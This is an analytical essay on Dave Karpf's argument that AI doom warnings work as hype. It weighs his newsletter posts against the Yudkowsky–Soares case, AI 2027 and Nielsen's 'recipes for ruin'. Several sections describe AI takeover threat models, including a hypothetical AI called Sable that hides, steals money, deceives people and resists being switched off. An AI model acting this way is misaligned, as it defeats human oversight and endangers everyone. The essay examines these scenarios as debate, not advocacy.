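# Dave Karpf's view that warnings of AI doom are a form of hype

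## Who Dave Karpf is and what he argues

Dave Karpf is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how Silicon Valley talks about the future. In recent years he has written often about two stories told by people in and around the AI industry, one in which AI brings riches and scientific wonders to everybody and one in which it escapes human control and kills everybody. Karpf thinks that the people telling both stories assume a machine far more powerful than any that exists or is about to exist, and that this belief is good for the companies selling AI. Some other critics go further and call the warnings a sales pitch. Karpf's position is more limited, and harder to pin down because it is spread across several years of newsletter posts.

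The people most worried about AI talk about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. "Doomer" is slang for someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill everyone, while a booster promises that AI will bring vast and general benefits. "Doomer" is often unfriendly, and a writer at the newsletter Slow Boring complains that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". Most AI safety writers, who write about preventing severe harm from advanced AI, are less certain of disaster than the best-known doomers. Evan Hubinger leads work at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans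 within a decade at above 10 percent, in a remark quoted by Wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Many of the arguments for doom took shape among the rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong.

### From old magazines to *Vaporware, Inc.*

Karpf came to this subject through politics rather than computing. In high school he joined the Sierra Student Coalition, the student arm of an American environmental group. He recalls in *New Flaming Hydra Essay, plus some early Vaporware reviews* (2026) that he was convinced he and his friends would save the planet. As an academic he wrote two books on digital politics. One of them, *The MoveOn Effect*, is about the transformation of American political advocacy. He finished the other in early 2016, when Donald Trump's campaign was still mostly treated as a joke, and by the time it came out Trump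 was president. He told the writer Benjamin Riley in an interview, *Back to the Futurity* (2026), that this put him off writing about the present, and that he wanted to study history "because history doesn't change".

In 2018 Karpf read the entire back catalogue of WIRED, the magazine that has covered and cheered on the digital revolution for three decades, and wrote an article for it called "Why the Future Never Arrives". He writes in *PRE-ORDER* (2026) that the faded futurism of the 1990s sounds identical to the promises of today's tech barons. He went through the magazines a second time and started a newsletter, *The Future, Now and Then*, to work out which ideas belonged in a book. After the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Karpf decided the book had to be a reply to it. He called the old issues of WIRED "receipts" showing that Andreessen's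 claims were not new and had never held up.

The book is *Vaporware, Inc.: How Silicon Valley Sells the Future to Control the Present*. Karpf finished the core manuscript in January 2026, and Norton will publish it on 12 January 2027. Until then, the only public evidence about it is the publisher's description, a few early reviews and endorsements, and Karpf's own remarks. These present the book as an attack on techno-optimism, the doctrine that technology will make the world better if regulators and journalists keep out of the way. They barely mention AI doom. One early reviewer, the technology critic Audrey Watters, calls the industry's current stories about AI "utterly, utterly dystopian", but that is her phrase, not Karpf's. His views on doom therefore have to come from the newsletter.

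### Futurity, vaporware and four genres of futurism

Much of Karpf's thinking relies on two words. One is "futurity", which he described to Riley as "the ambient collective sense of what comes next". It is closer to a mood than to a forecast, and Karpf thinks that companies work hard to create it. He titled a post "Silicon Valley runs on Futurity" on 6 January 2024, and returned to the phrase on 23 May 2025 in *OpenAI has an unsubtle communications strategy*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just announced that it was buying a start-up belonging to the iPhone's designer, Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion in stock, though the start-up had no prototype to show. Karpf asked why this was news at all. He answered that OpenAI spends cash quickly and depends on investors who act on hunches about the future, so it has to keep making exciting announcements. "The cadence is the point," he wrote. The post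 discusses only good news and doesn't cover warnings of doom.

Vaporware is an old term for a product that a company announces and promotes but never delivers. Karpf extends the term to whole futures. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* (10 December 2024), he gives the example of Elon Musk, who advised against investing in high-speed rail, saying his own tunnelling company had something better coming. Musk never tried to build it. Karpf reads the promise as an attempt to exercise power, since it worked against a public project that would have competed with one of Musk's companies. The point of the book's subtitle is that a promised future can have its intended effect even if it never arrives.

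Not every statement about the future does such work. In *What we talk about when we talk about The Future*, of 19 January 2024, Karpf sorted futurism into four genres:

- Pundits guess at what comes next in order to say something lively about the present, and little hangs on whether they are right.
- Professional futurists, at least the Silicon Valley kind, sell optimism to wealthy clients. In Karpf's view their cheerfulness hides a political programme in which entrepreneurs make history and everyone else stays on the sidelines.
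- Cassandras describe a disaster in the hope of preventing it.
- Science fiction writers use the future as a setting, sometimes as a warning, and owe nobody a policy proposal.

He advised readers to watch above all for "load-bearing" futures, the ones that carry real weight.

His remarks on Cassandras matter most here, because he distinguishes them from doomers. A doomer says that the end is nigh, while a Cassandra says "the end is nigh, unless…", which assumes that people can change course. Karpf, a former environmental campaigner, is fond of the genre. He cites the ozone hole and the Y2K computer bug, two cases where people heeded a warning, fixed the problem, and then gave the warners little credit. He also concedes that a good warning can look just like a moral panic, and that the way to tell them apart is to check the evidence for both the problem and the proposed remedy. The essay does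 not apply this distinction to AI, but doing so would place many so-called doomers in the genre that Karpf respects, since people who call for a pause or a ban are plainly saying "unless". Whether they deserve a hearing would then depend on their evidence.

### What he has said about doom

Karpf made his most direct statement that warnings can work as promotion early on, in *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* in April 2023. He was responding to an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, which called for a six-month pause in AI development. Karpf argued that a technology can do harm by working as advertised on a much larger scale. Apple's AirTags, for example, find lost keys but also let stalkers follow women. A technology can also do harm by failing to work as advertised after institutions have come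 to rely on it. His later example was ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system that police departments bought for millions and whose error rates never fell far enough to make it reliable.

Karpf thought that the letter's signatories should have been worrying about an AI that doesn't work rather than one that does. Such thought experiments, he wrote, "can often descend into criti-hype", technology critics' word for criticism that accepts the sellers' claims and so spreads them. He found the letter interesting as science fiction, but complained that it "promotes the very companies and products" its signatories meant to criticise. He nonetheless agreed with its call for a pause, which he wanted so that people could learn the technology's limits.

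Karpf came closest to saying that doom and utopia share a premise in *Five things I believe about actually-existing AI today*, published on 16 July 2025. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalists' founding figure and the best-known doomer, and the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* "assume that we will have superintelligent AI very soon" and expect disaster. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, agree about the timing but expect something wonderful. Karpf was more worried that the US Department of Defense had just announced a $200 million contract with xAI, whose chatbot Grok had been calling itself "MechaHitler".

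In *Book Review*, a 2025 piece on Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, Karpf says that Becker documents how the work of several thinkers "supports, and receives support from, the tech billionaire class". These thinkers include Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warn of extinction, and Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to a merger of humans and machines. But Karpf is summarising and praising Becker's work here, and he does not say what form the support takes for the doomers.

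On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic over fears about AI, after working there for a few weeks or at most a few months (Tenbarge, 2026, *I don't believe AI will kill us all*). Karpf responded two days later in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, where he linked to a post by Hubinger. He wrote that the insiders' alarm "isn't just marketing hype" and that they believe what they are saying, but added that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. He attributed their conviction partly to their social circle, since "practically the entire AI safety community" also belongs to the rationalist community. This sweeping claim fits poorly with his own description of the 2023 letter, which he said dozens of major figures in AI research had signed.

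### The argument in four steps

Put in order, these pieces make an argument:

1. Stories of AI doom and stories of AI utopia both assume an all-powerful AI (the shared-premise claim).
2. Nobody has good grounds for that assumption.
3. Belief in an all-powerful AI helps the companies building it (the benefit claim).
4. So warnings of doom work as hype for those companies.

The order of the claims is a reconstruction, as is some of the wording. To support the shared-premise claim, Karpf says that both camps expect superintelligence soon. "All-powerful" is a stronger description, because a machine could outthink people at nearly everything and still be constrained by physical limits, rivals or an off switch. His sentence therefore doesn't establish the claim as listed without a further argument.

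He says outright that the assumption lacks support, and his claim is stronger than the list requires. In 2023 he denied that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can) was close. In 2026 he called the industry's stories about the future false. His reasons are largely historical. He has read thirty years of technology companies' promises and thinks the companies overpromise.

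Karpf argues at length that promises about AI benefit the people who make them. In the December 2024 post, he says that Altman talks of solving "all of physics" because he hopes to raise trillions of dollars. Karpf offers much less to show that threats bring the same benefit, only the remark about the 2023 letter and the line about Becker's billionaires. He leaves the reader to supply the reasoning, which is presumably that an investor who hears that AI could end the world concludes that it must be worth owning. That may be true, but it is a claim about how investors and the public react, and Karpf doesn't test it in these posts.

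Karpf himself draws this conclusion only about a single open letter and about a style of thinking that he says "often" goes that way. The general claim about warnings of doom is a reconstruction of his view.

### Three meanings of hype

How far he would accept that verdict depends on what "hype" means. It can mean a false or wildly exaggerated claim, a claim that promotes a product whatever its author intends, or a claim that someone makes in order to promote a product. A warning can sell a product even if it is sincere or true, so showing that doom talk helps OpenAI raise money would not show that the talk is wrong.

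Karpf's words clearly support a charge of falsehood, at least against the idea that superintelligence is nearly here. They also support a charge of unintended promotion against the pause letter. He accuses boosters of deliberate promotion, writing in 2024 that Musk and Altman make predictions whose "intent is to set a vision and bring in resources". He declines to make the same accusation against the insiders who warn of doom. The word "just" in "this isn't just marketing hype" leaves open the possibility that their alarm is good marketing as well as sincere, but he grants the sincerity without hedging.

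Other critics do allege a motive, and readers sometimes confuse their views with his. According to Wennerberg, the technology critic Paris Marx has described apocalypse scenarios as a "science fictional storyline" intended to hype the companies' products and play down more ordinary harms. Richard Seymour's essay for Jacobin, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), makes the accusation in its title. Evidence that AI researchers honestly fear their own work would count heavily against the claim in Seymour's title, but not against Karpf's view, because he has already conceded that they do.

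### His position in autumn 2026

Two days before he wrote about the insiders' alarm, Karpf summed up his view of the technology in the subtitle of *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026): "A.I. isn't vaporware. But the A.I. future ABSOLUTELY is." He wrote there that AI coding tools have made significant strides. He does not write code and defers to people who do, many of whom find the tools useful. He called this a big deal for coders and "an interesting, but bounded, phenomenon".

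Karpf has become less skeptical about generative AI since 2025. In July of that year he doubted that it would ever count as a general purpose technology, one that changes work across the whole economy as electricity did, and guessed that it would matter about as much as the word processor. On 12 November 2026 he told Riley that "we can probably call it" one, though he dislikes the term. He noted that he had finished his manuscript before AI's effect on coding was clear, and that mathematicians were now impressed too. He said the systems kept passing benchmarks that would have surprised him a year or two earlier, and he wanted to be humble about that.

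He did not extend that humility to the industry's stories about the future, which he told Riley were "still obviously false". But the evidence he cites has changed. In April 2023 he cited Google's chatbot Bard, which invented a different book by a different author when he asked it to summarise *The MoveOn Effect*. In November 2026 he cited the companies' valuations, which he thinks make sense only if AI becomes nearly the whole world economy.

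## Whether arguments for AI doom assume an all-powerful machine

Karpf's argument starts with a claim about what people have written, which anyone can check by reading their work. In 2024 he advised readers to take the claims of Cassandras "seriously enough to fairly evaluate them". It seems reasonable to ask how far he has done this with the people who warn about AI, and then to look at what they argue.

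### Whom Karpf answers

He named several of them in his review of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, published on 1 May 2025, but left it to Becker to answer them. Karpf says he would have wanted to write this book himself if he had a doctorate in astrophysics, as Becker does. The main argument about AI safety he relays is Becker's attack on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Some longtermists rank a minuscule chance of saving the 10<sup>52</sup> people who might someday exist above saving a billion people today. By the same arithmetic, money for AI safety research does trillions of times more good than money for preventing malaria. Becker replies that the probabilities have very little basis, and that the conclusion fails if they are wrong.

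This is a good objection to that calculation, but the best-known doomers don't need it to make their case. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is likely, and Hubinger put the chance of it within a decade above 10 percent. At those odds, they don't need to count people not yet born, because the disaster would kill everyone now alive.

Karpf's 2022 essay *against jackpot longtermism* responds to a specific argument by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill asks us to imagine that a hiker drops a glass bottle and a child later cuts herself on the shards. He says it doesn't matter whether this happens in a week or a century. Karpf replied that over a century other people acquire a duty to clean up the glass, which turns a question about one person's morals into a question about how a society governs itself. He concluded that we owe more to people fifty years away than to people 750 years away. This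 ethical argument has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Karpf also wrote that we should of course guard against existential risks, but he objected that longtermists do so to the exclusion of everything else.

The same essay has his clearest statement of the shared premise. Karpf takes the word "critihype" from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology, and would use it again in his response to the pause letter. Here he applies it to AI ethicists who believe what sellers say about current systems and who also expect enormous advances soon. He says university researchers who aren't trying to raise money have made an extremely strong case that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is nowhere near and may never exist. He doesn't address any argument that AGI is near, and the part of his description about current systems doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who is worried about machines that nobody has built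 yet.

In March 2025 he did take up such an argument, or at least a prominent statement of its conclusion. The columnist Ezra Klein had written that AGI was imminent. In *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, Karpf (2025) admitted that he didn't know whether Klein was right, since Klein had sources inside the industry and he did not. But he doubted the claim because of "the sheer convenience of the proposal". As he saw it, the US government was being torn apart and the climate was getting worse, and now a machine was supposed to arrive and fix everything. He compared this to the reasoning of science fiction writers and venture capitalists, who start from the future they want, work out which breakthroughs it would require, and then suppose that those breakthroughs will come.

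This objection is hard to turn against the doomers, because wishful thinking might lead someone to believe in a machine that rescues us from our politics, but it is a strange explanation for believing in one that kills us. But Karpf also says that Silicon Valley always imagines one last thorny problem before abundance, whereas in real science it is "thorny problems all the way down", with each solution exposing new difficulties. If that is right, it counts against anyone who expects AI to improve itself at a runaway pace, whether they look forward to it or dread it.

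Elsewhere he writes about groups or other subjects. In his July 2025 post, he spends part of a sentence on the forecasters of *AI 2027*, who include the blogger Scott Alexander. In September 2026 he criticized rationalists as a community. Karpf (2024), *‘On the Edge’ Puts Its Bets in the Wrong Places*, is a review of a Nate Silver book with a good deal about AI and extinction, but Karpf says his quarrel with Silver was over gambling and the risks it creates for society. He never goes through a doomer's argument in these pieces to show which step fails.

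### The case made by Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known version of that argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads as president. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes the same case in a few pages.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* first argues that machines could surpass human intelligence. Evolution had to fit the brain through a birth canal and run it on about twenty watts, using neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computer chips switch billions of times a second, and a program can be copied in minutes, while a human expert takes decades to train. Machines already play chess and Go better than any person. So a machine could in principle be better than us at nearly everything, including research and persuasion.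 The book argues for this great capability rather than assuming it, and the argument is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish when such a machine will arrive. The book is open about this, comparing the matter to an ice cube in hot water, which anybody can tell will melt without knowing which way each molecule will go. The "if" in the title is meant seriously, so Karpf's summary, that Yudkowsky expects superintelligence "very soon", is a poor description of the book's argument, however well it fits *AI 2027*.

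The next steps concern the goals such a machine would have. Engineers don't write a modern AI system line by line. They set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on its tasks, and nobody can read the result and say what goals it has. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks will tend to produce one that pursues goals stubbornly, because doing so helps it succeed. They also think the goals will be the wrong ones, and they compare this to evolution. Evolution "trained" our ancestors to seek out energy-rich food, but people now drink soda sweetened with sucralose, which has no energy. A preference that matched the trainer's aim in the old environment stopped matching it in a new one. None of these steps requires the machine to be enormously powerful. A rather dim machine could have the wrong goals, and its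 developers would notice and fix it.

Capability matters most in the next step, where the machine beats us. Almost any goal, they say, is easier to achieve with more energy and materials and without the risk of being switched off, and humans use those resources and might switch the machine off. They decline to say exactly how it would win, but compare the situation to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human champion. A player can't predict Stockfish's moves but can predict that it will win. They also ask the reader to imagine an Aztec soldier watching the first Spanish ship arrive, unable to guess that the strangers carry sticks that kill from a distance.

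Yudkowsky and Soares take a lot for granted in their chess comparison, because both players in a chess game start with the same pieces. A strong human has a chance against a program that starts without its queen, since the program's skill has to make up for the missing piece. A new AI would start without hands, factories or legal standing, in a world where eight billion people have all three. Yudkowsky and Soares know this, and they devote the middle of their book to a story about how an AI called Sable might overcome these disadvantages, but a story shows only that something could happen. They are certain of the outcome because they think the difference in ability would be so large that the starting position would hardly matter, and they do more to illustrate that difference than to establish that it would be so large.

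The final step, which makes the problem urgent, is that the methods have to work the first time on a superintelligence. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it, and people could not safely practise on a comparable machine. This argument depends on a sharp break between the machines we can test and the first one that could defeat us. Earlier MIRI writing attributed this break to a feedback loop. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, describes how AIs good at AI research would build better ones, which would build better ones still, until the process "yields a single AI agent which exceeds all humans, collectively, in all mental abilities". If progress is more gradual, or if several AIs of similar strength keep each other in check, the case that people get only one try is weaker. Karpf's remark about thorny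 problems would be useful if he aimed it at this step.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares think an international agreement to stop AI development could prevent disaster. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with a more pessimistic post by Yudkowsky from April 1, 2022. Ostensibly an April Fool's joke, the post announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". Unlike that post, the book warns of doom "unless" people act, which makes Yudkowsky and Soares Cassandras by Karpf's definition.

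### All-powerful, or more capable than humanity

Some critics think the book assumes a nearly all-powerful machine. *Who serves whom?*, a review from the Institute of Current World Affairs, reports that the writer Cory Doctorow treats the book as a prime example of warnings that make AI products seem more impressive. In the reviewer's summary, the book lends credibility to the technology's "alleged omnipotence".

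Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence with limits. It outdoes humans only where there is room to do better, and no mind can win at noughts and crosses against a careful opponent. Sable, the AI in their story, spends much of it weak and in hiding. It has to steal money and trick people into working for it, and it puts off building a smarter successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals, the same problem its makers had with it. An all-powerful machine wouldn't need to do any of this. Sable has technology far beyond ours by the end, but it gets that technology by winning, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't need it to have it at the start.

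"More capable than humanity" describes the assumption better than "all-powerful", but it still covers a wide range. Many copies of a machine slightly better than our best scientists and generals might be enough to create a serious risk of disaster. For everyone to die, the machine has to be better than all of us together, by enough to overcome our head start and any other AIs on our side. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent therefore needs a much weaker premise than Yudkowsky does, but Karpf tends to treat the two as one camp.

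The charge of assuming too much is stronger against *AI 2027*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes the scenario seriously but disputes it. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) describes the story as ending by 2030 in either utopia or total annihilation, so it includes both of the forecasts that Karpf compares. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. He points out that a world that can cure nearly any disease should also be better at stopping an engineered plague. However, the forecasters do not simply assume superintelligence, as they published long supplements on computing power and on how quickly AI might speed up AI research. Critics who think these extrapolations are bad should specify which ones.

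Karpf's argument depends on a premise that boosters and doomers share and that has no good grounds. He is right that there are no good grounds for expecting an all-powerful machine, but the best-known doomers don't assume one. Boosters and doomers do both assume a machine more capable than humanity, but it is much harder to show that there are no good grounds for expecting that, and his essays on longtermism and on miracles mostly don't try.

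### Danger without a rogue machine

Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, assumes less than either. In *ASI Existential Risk* (2025) he argues that people worry too much about whether a superintelligence would slip out of our control. He worries instead about the power that comes from understanding the world very well. Deep knowledge of physics gave us both reactors and bombs, and a system that speeds up science will also speed up the discovery of ways to destroy things. Some of these might be cheap and simple enough for a small group to use. He calls them "recipes for ruin".

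The machine in this account can be perfectly obedient, with no goals of its own and no need to outwit anybody. It has to be good enough at science to find such a recipe, or to help someone who could not have found it alone, and a person then uses it. Solving alignment would not help much, because an AI that does what its user wants would also help a user who wants to kill people. Nielsen thinks alignment research may make matters worse, since it makes AI systems easier to sell and so brings more powerful ones sooner.

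Nielsen's case also has an uncertain premise, but it is about nature more than about AI. Nobody knows whether cheap recipes for mass destruction exist. We were lucky with nuclear weapons, because enriching uranium takes an industrial plant, and this has kept the bomb in the hands of states. The next discovery may be easier to use. Nobody knows whether defences would keep pace either, which is Buterin's point again. But this is far from assuming an all-powerful machine, and Karpf already accepts a similar idea. His example of the AirTag, which helps stalkers because it works, is a small case of the harm Nielsen has in mind.

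### When opposites share a premise

Even if Karpf is right about the texts, and doomers and boosters do start from the same belief about how powerful AI will become, that belief could still be true. Early in the twentieth century the chemist Frederick Soddy thought that the energy inside atoms might turn deserts into gardens. H. G. Wells read him and in 1914 published a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. Both believed that atoms contain a vast store of energy which people would learn to release, and they were right about that, even though electricity never became too cheap to meter and there has so far been no general nuclear war.

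Nanotechnology is a contrasting case. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. He predicted that they could bring great abundance, but also that runaway copies might destroy life on Earth. A famous warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, published in WIRED in 2000, relied partly on the same idea. Nobody has built such an assembler. Opposite forecasts can therefore share a premise that is either true or false, and finding out which requires looking at the evidence for it.

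AI safety writers and their allies often make a version of this reply to critics. A writer at Slow Boring argues that powerful technologies with a massive upside often have a significant downside too, and that this is ordinary and no sign of hype. The same writer suspects that most people who reject doom are skeptical about AI rather than optimistic. This fits Karpf well, since he thinks nobody is about to build a superintelligence, not that one would be kind to us. But pointing out that his opponents agree on how powerful a superintelligence would be doesn't show that they are mistaken.

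Karpf's point is better put as a criticism of how the debate is run. A shared premise can go unexamined if only people who accept it are invited to the debate. When an audience hears Altman promise that superintelligence will cure disease and Yudkowsky answer that it will kill everyone, the audience may well assume that superintelligence is coming, because neither man disputes it. People who doubt it, or who want to talk about biased policing software, don't get a turn. Karpf complained of something like this in 2022, when he contrasted critihype with the work of Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender on the flaws of systems already in use. This criticism could be fair even if Yudkowsky turned out to be right.

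Karpf offers no count of how often this happens in newspapers, hearings and conference panels. The premise gets plenty of scrutiny from people who write about the subject at length. Kraus calls the questions behind the doom case unsettled in his title, and Buterin, who shares many of the doomers' worries, disputes the scenario's picture of one AI getting far ahead of everybody else. The doomers also have a reason to argue for the premise in public. They want governments to stop the most valuable companies in the world from building a technology, and they won't persuade a skeptical official by assuming it can be built.

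## What past forecasts and present AI systems show

Karpf's doubts about superintelligence rest mainly on how the forecasts in old issues of WIRED turned out. Every semester he assigns his students the 1997 cover story "The Long Boom", in which the futurists Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden predicted 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world.

In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf picks out the passages that have aged worst. Schwartz and Leyden expected fossil fuels to remain a main source of power but become clean, Russia to have the basics of a solid economy by about 2005, and people to reach Mars by 2020. They also thought that growing wealth would make Americans more generous to those left behind. Leyden has since judged that the broad story came true. Karpf thinks that people who reinterpret their old forecasts to make them seem right will never learn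 from them.

Still, Leyden has a point about the technology. By his count, 25 million people used the internet when "The Long Boom" came out, and 4 billion did by 2020. Most of the article's worst misses were about politics and society. Karpf partly concedes this, since he finds the technologies in Leyden's newer forecasts plausible and objects mainly to what Leyden says about social behaviour. This limits what anyone can infer from the article about superintelligence, because that dispute is mostly over what machines will be able to do.

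The article is also an odd choice of evidence against people who predict disaster. Schwartz and Leyden added a sidebar of ten things that might spoil the boom, including a Russian slide into kleptocracy and "an uncontrollable plague". Leyden admits that all ten happened in some form. The warnings were vague enough to come true easily, but they still held up better than many of the promises in the main text.

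Karpf used this history to answer Marc Andreessen's manifesto in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* (October 2023). Andreessen had written that more technology can solve any material problem, and that slowing AI down would cost lives and so amount to a form of murder. Karpf replied that WIRED's founders had said much the same thirty years earlier, and that enough time had passed to check. They had promised that technology would solve environmental problems, but he described the trends as "somewhere between bad and cataclysmic", despite some recent progress in clean energy. They had also promised that growth would make everyone better off, but he said the result was the largest wealth gap since the 1920s. He wanted the public to judge technology investors by their track records instead of their ambitions.

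This is a good reply to Andreessen, but Andreessen is a booster who wants AI sooner. Karpf mentions existential risk only in passing, in a list of things regulators could look into while the government also paid for more chip factories. He calls the risk "low probability" and doesn't explain why.

### How much a bad record proves

Karpf also teased the investors for posing as Bayesians while failing "to update a single one of their priors". A prior is the probability you give a claim before looking at the evidence, and you use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the evidence should change it. You can use the same rule to judge how much weight to give a record of failed forecasts.

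Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 confident forecasts about a new technology come true. Now suppose that some evidence turns up, such as a run of striking laboratory results, which is five times as likely if a forecast is true as if it is false. Say it appears for half of the true forecasts and a tenth of the false ones. That makes 5 true forecasts with such evidence and 9 false ones, so a forecast that has the evidence behind it has 5 chances in 14 of coming true, or about 36 percent. A second piece of evidence, just as strong and independent of the first, would raise the chance to about 74 percent. (Independence is hard to come by, as two test scores from the same AI model are partly the same news.)

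A bad record is therefore a good reason to start with a low probability, but it can't settle the final estimate. The subject of the forecast also matters. A 36 percent chance of success might be a poor bet for an investor who has been promised a sure thing, but the same chance of a machine that could kill everybody would be an emergency, and so would the 10 percent we started with.

Karpf doesn't count how many of WIRED's forecasts failed, and he chose the ones he quotes. In a passage quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, he says some contributors to the magazine's January 2000 predictions issue were prescient. A list of forecasters drawn up by someone else would be a better basis for a prior. A check of this kind, which Dan Luu describes in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, supports Karpf. In 2022, Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that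 their predictions and reasoning were generally wrong.

But forecasts by futurists may not be the right comparison. Quartz looked back at 25 technology predictions from roughly 1993 to 1997 and concluded that the worst misses came from people who assumed the limits of the day would last. Luu reviewed the predictions of Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI skeptic who in November 2024 called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose 22 percent the next year. A history of wrongly predicting failure should count against people who say AI is about to stall, if overpromising counts against Altman.

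### Karpf's own forecasts

Karpf would accept being judged this way. He likes a maxim by the writer Dan Davies, "If you don't make predictions, you'll never know what to be surprised by", and says his best thinking comes from getting things wrong. In April 2026 Karpf built a post about Elon Musk around a prediction that Karpf himself had gotten wrong.

Karpf's best forecast was about virtual reality. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook would become a "metaverse company" within about five years, with people wearing headsets to work and socialise in a shared virtual world. Karpf wrote in WIRED that year that the headsets already worked well enough but too few people wanted them. Enthusiasts berated him online for days, and the founder of one headset company bet him a dinner. Zuckerberg's company went on to spend more than $80 billion on the project, but hardly anyone used it.

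When people on social media took the metaverse's failure as a preview of what would happen to generative AI, Karpf disagreed. In his 20 March 2026 post *Oh no how what will happen to my pretend-mansion now?*, he says the metaverse shows that no digital future is inevitable, but that the analogy shouldn't go much further. People tried virtual reality and dropped it, while some people are getting addicted to chatbots. He thinks AI's problems come from overreliance. Companies spend too much on it and push it into medicine, law and therapy, where it works badly, and heavy users stop exercising their own minds. This distinction weakens his broader historical argument, because the metaverse is one of the clearest failures in his collection and he has explained why AI is different.

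His assessment of GPT-5 has held up much worse. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 after years of build-up. On 15 August, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, Karpf wrote that it "blew no one's mind" and compared the improvement over GPT-4 to a new model of iPhone. Naive AI futurism was his term for the belief that progress will continue at its present pace as long as companies add more chips and data. He showed a graph that rose steeply, then zoomed out to show that it was the lower part of an S-curve, on which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

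Karpf also states the shared-premise claim bluntly in the post, saying that the AI "boomers" and doomers "all agree that our machine overlords are on the verge of arrival". He says they believe this because they see the models improving and see no reason for the improvement to slow down. He paraphrases the *AI 2027* forecasters as thinking that the "pace of change probably keeps going into infinity". Unlike most of his writing about doom, this is an objection to a particular step in an argument, and later events can test it.

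The results so far count against Karpf's view. That same month Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for advanced AI, joined a forecasting panel that was asked about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls predicting a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most predictions. AI systems reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

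On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, the best-known open questions in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would first solve such a problem in about 2054.

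Karpf had made no forecast about mathematics. He made two explicit predictions in the GPT-5 post: that critics would keep comparing the model with what boosters had promised, and that boosters would keep comparing it with GPT-4. Both were likely to come true. He was also right that GPT-5 fell short of its advertising, and he said he was only holding the technology to the standard that boosters had set. But when he drew the S-curve, he made the stronger claim that the slowdown had begun.

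Nobody can tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. Progress in AI will presumably level off at some point, but a doomer can accept this and still worry that it will do so far above human ability. To use the curve as an argument against superintelligence, Karpf would need a reason to think that progress will level off early, and one disappointing product launch wasn't much of a reason.

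Lifland and Kokotajlo, whom Karpf mocked, graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that AI had progressed at roughly 65 percent of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Their forecast was too fast, but much closer than a forecast of a plateau would have been. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were also only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. They overpromised, but far less than the promoters of the metaverse did.

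Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so he has a stake in showing that skeptics were slow. His title is also a little too sweeping. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent, though forecasters underestimated progress on a test of hacking skill by 20 points. The good forecasts were about capabilities. Todd notes that, as he and most forecasters expected, AI has had no large effect on economic growth or employment so far.

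Karpf has noticed some of this. Eight days before the Riemann proof, he told Riley that AI "does keep surprising me", and said his one trick is to take seriously what he used to believe and then ask what he got wrong. But he dismissed the industry's stories about the future, and when he guessed what would remain after a financial crash, he said we will probably be "chatting with Google instead of searching with Google".

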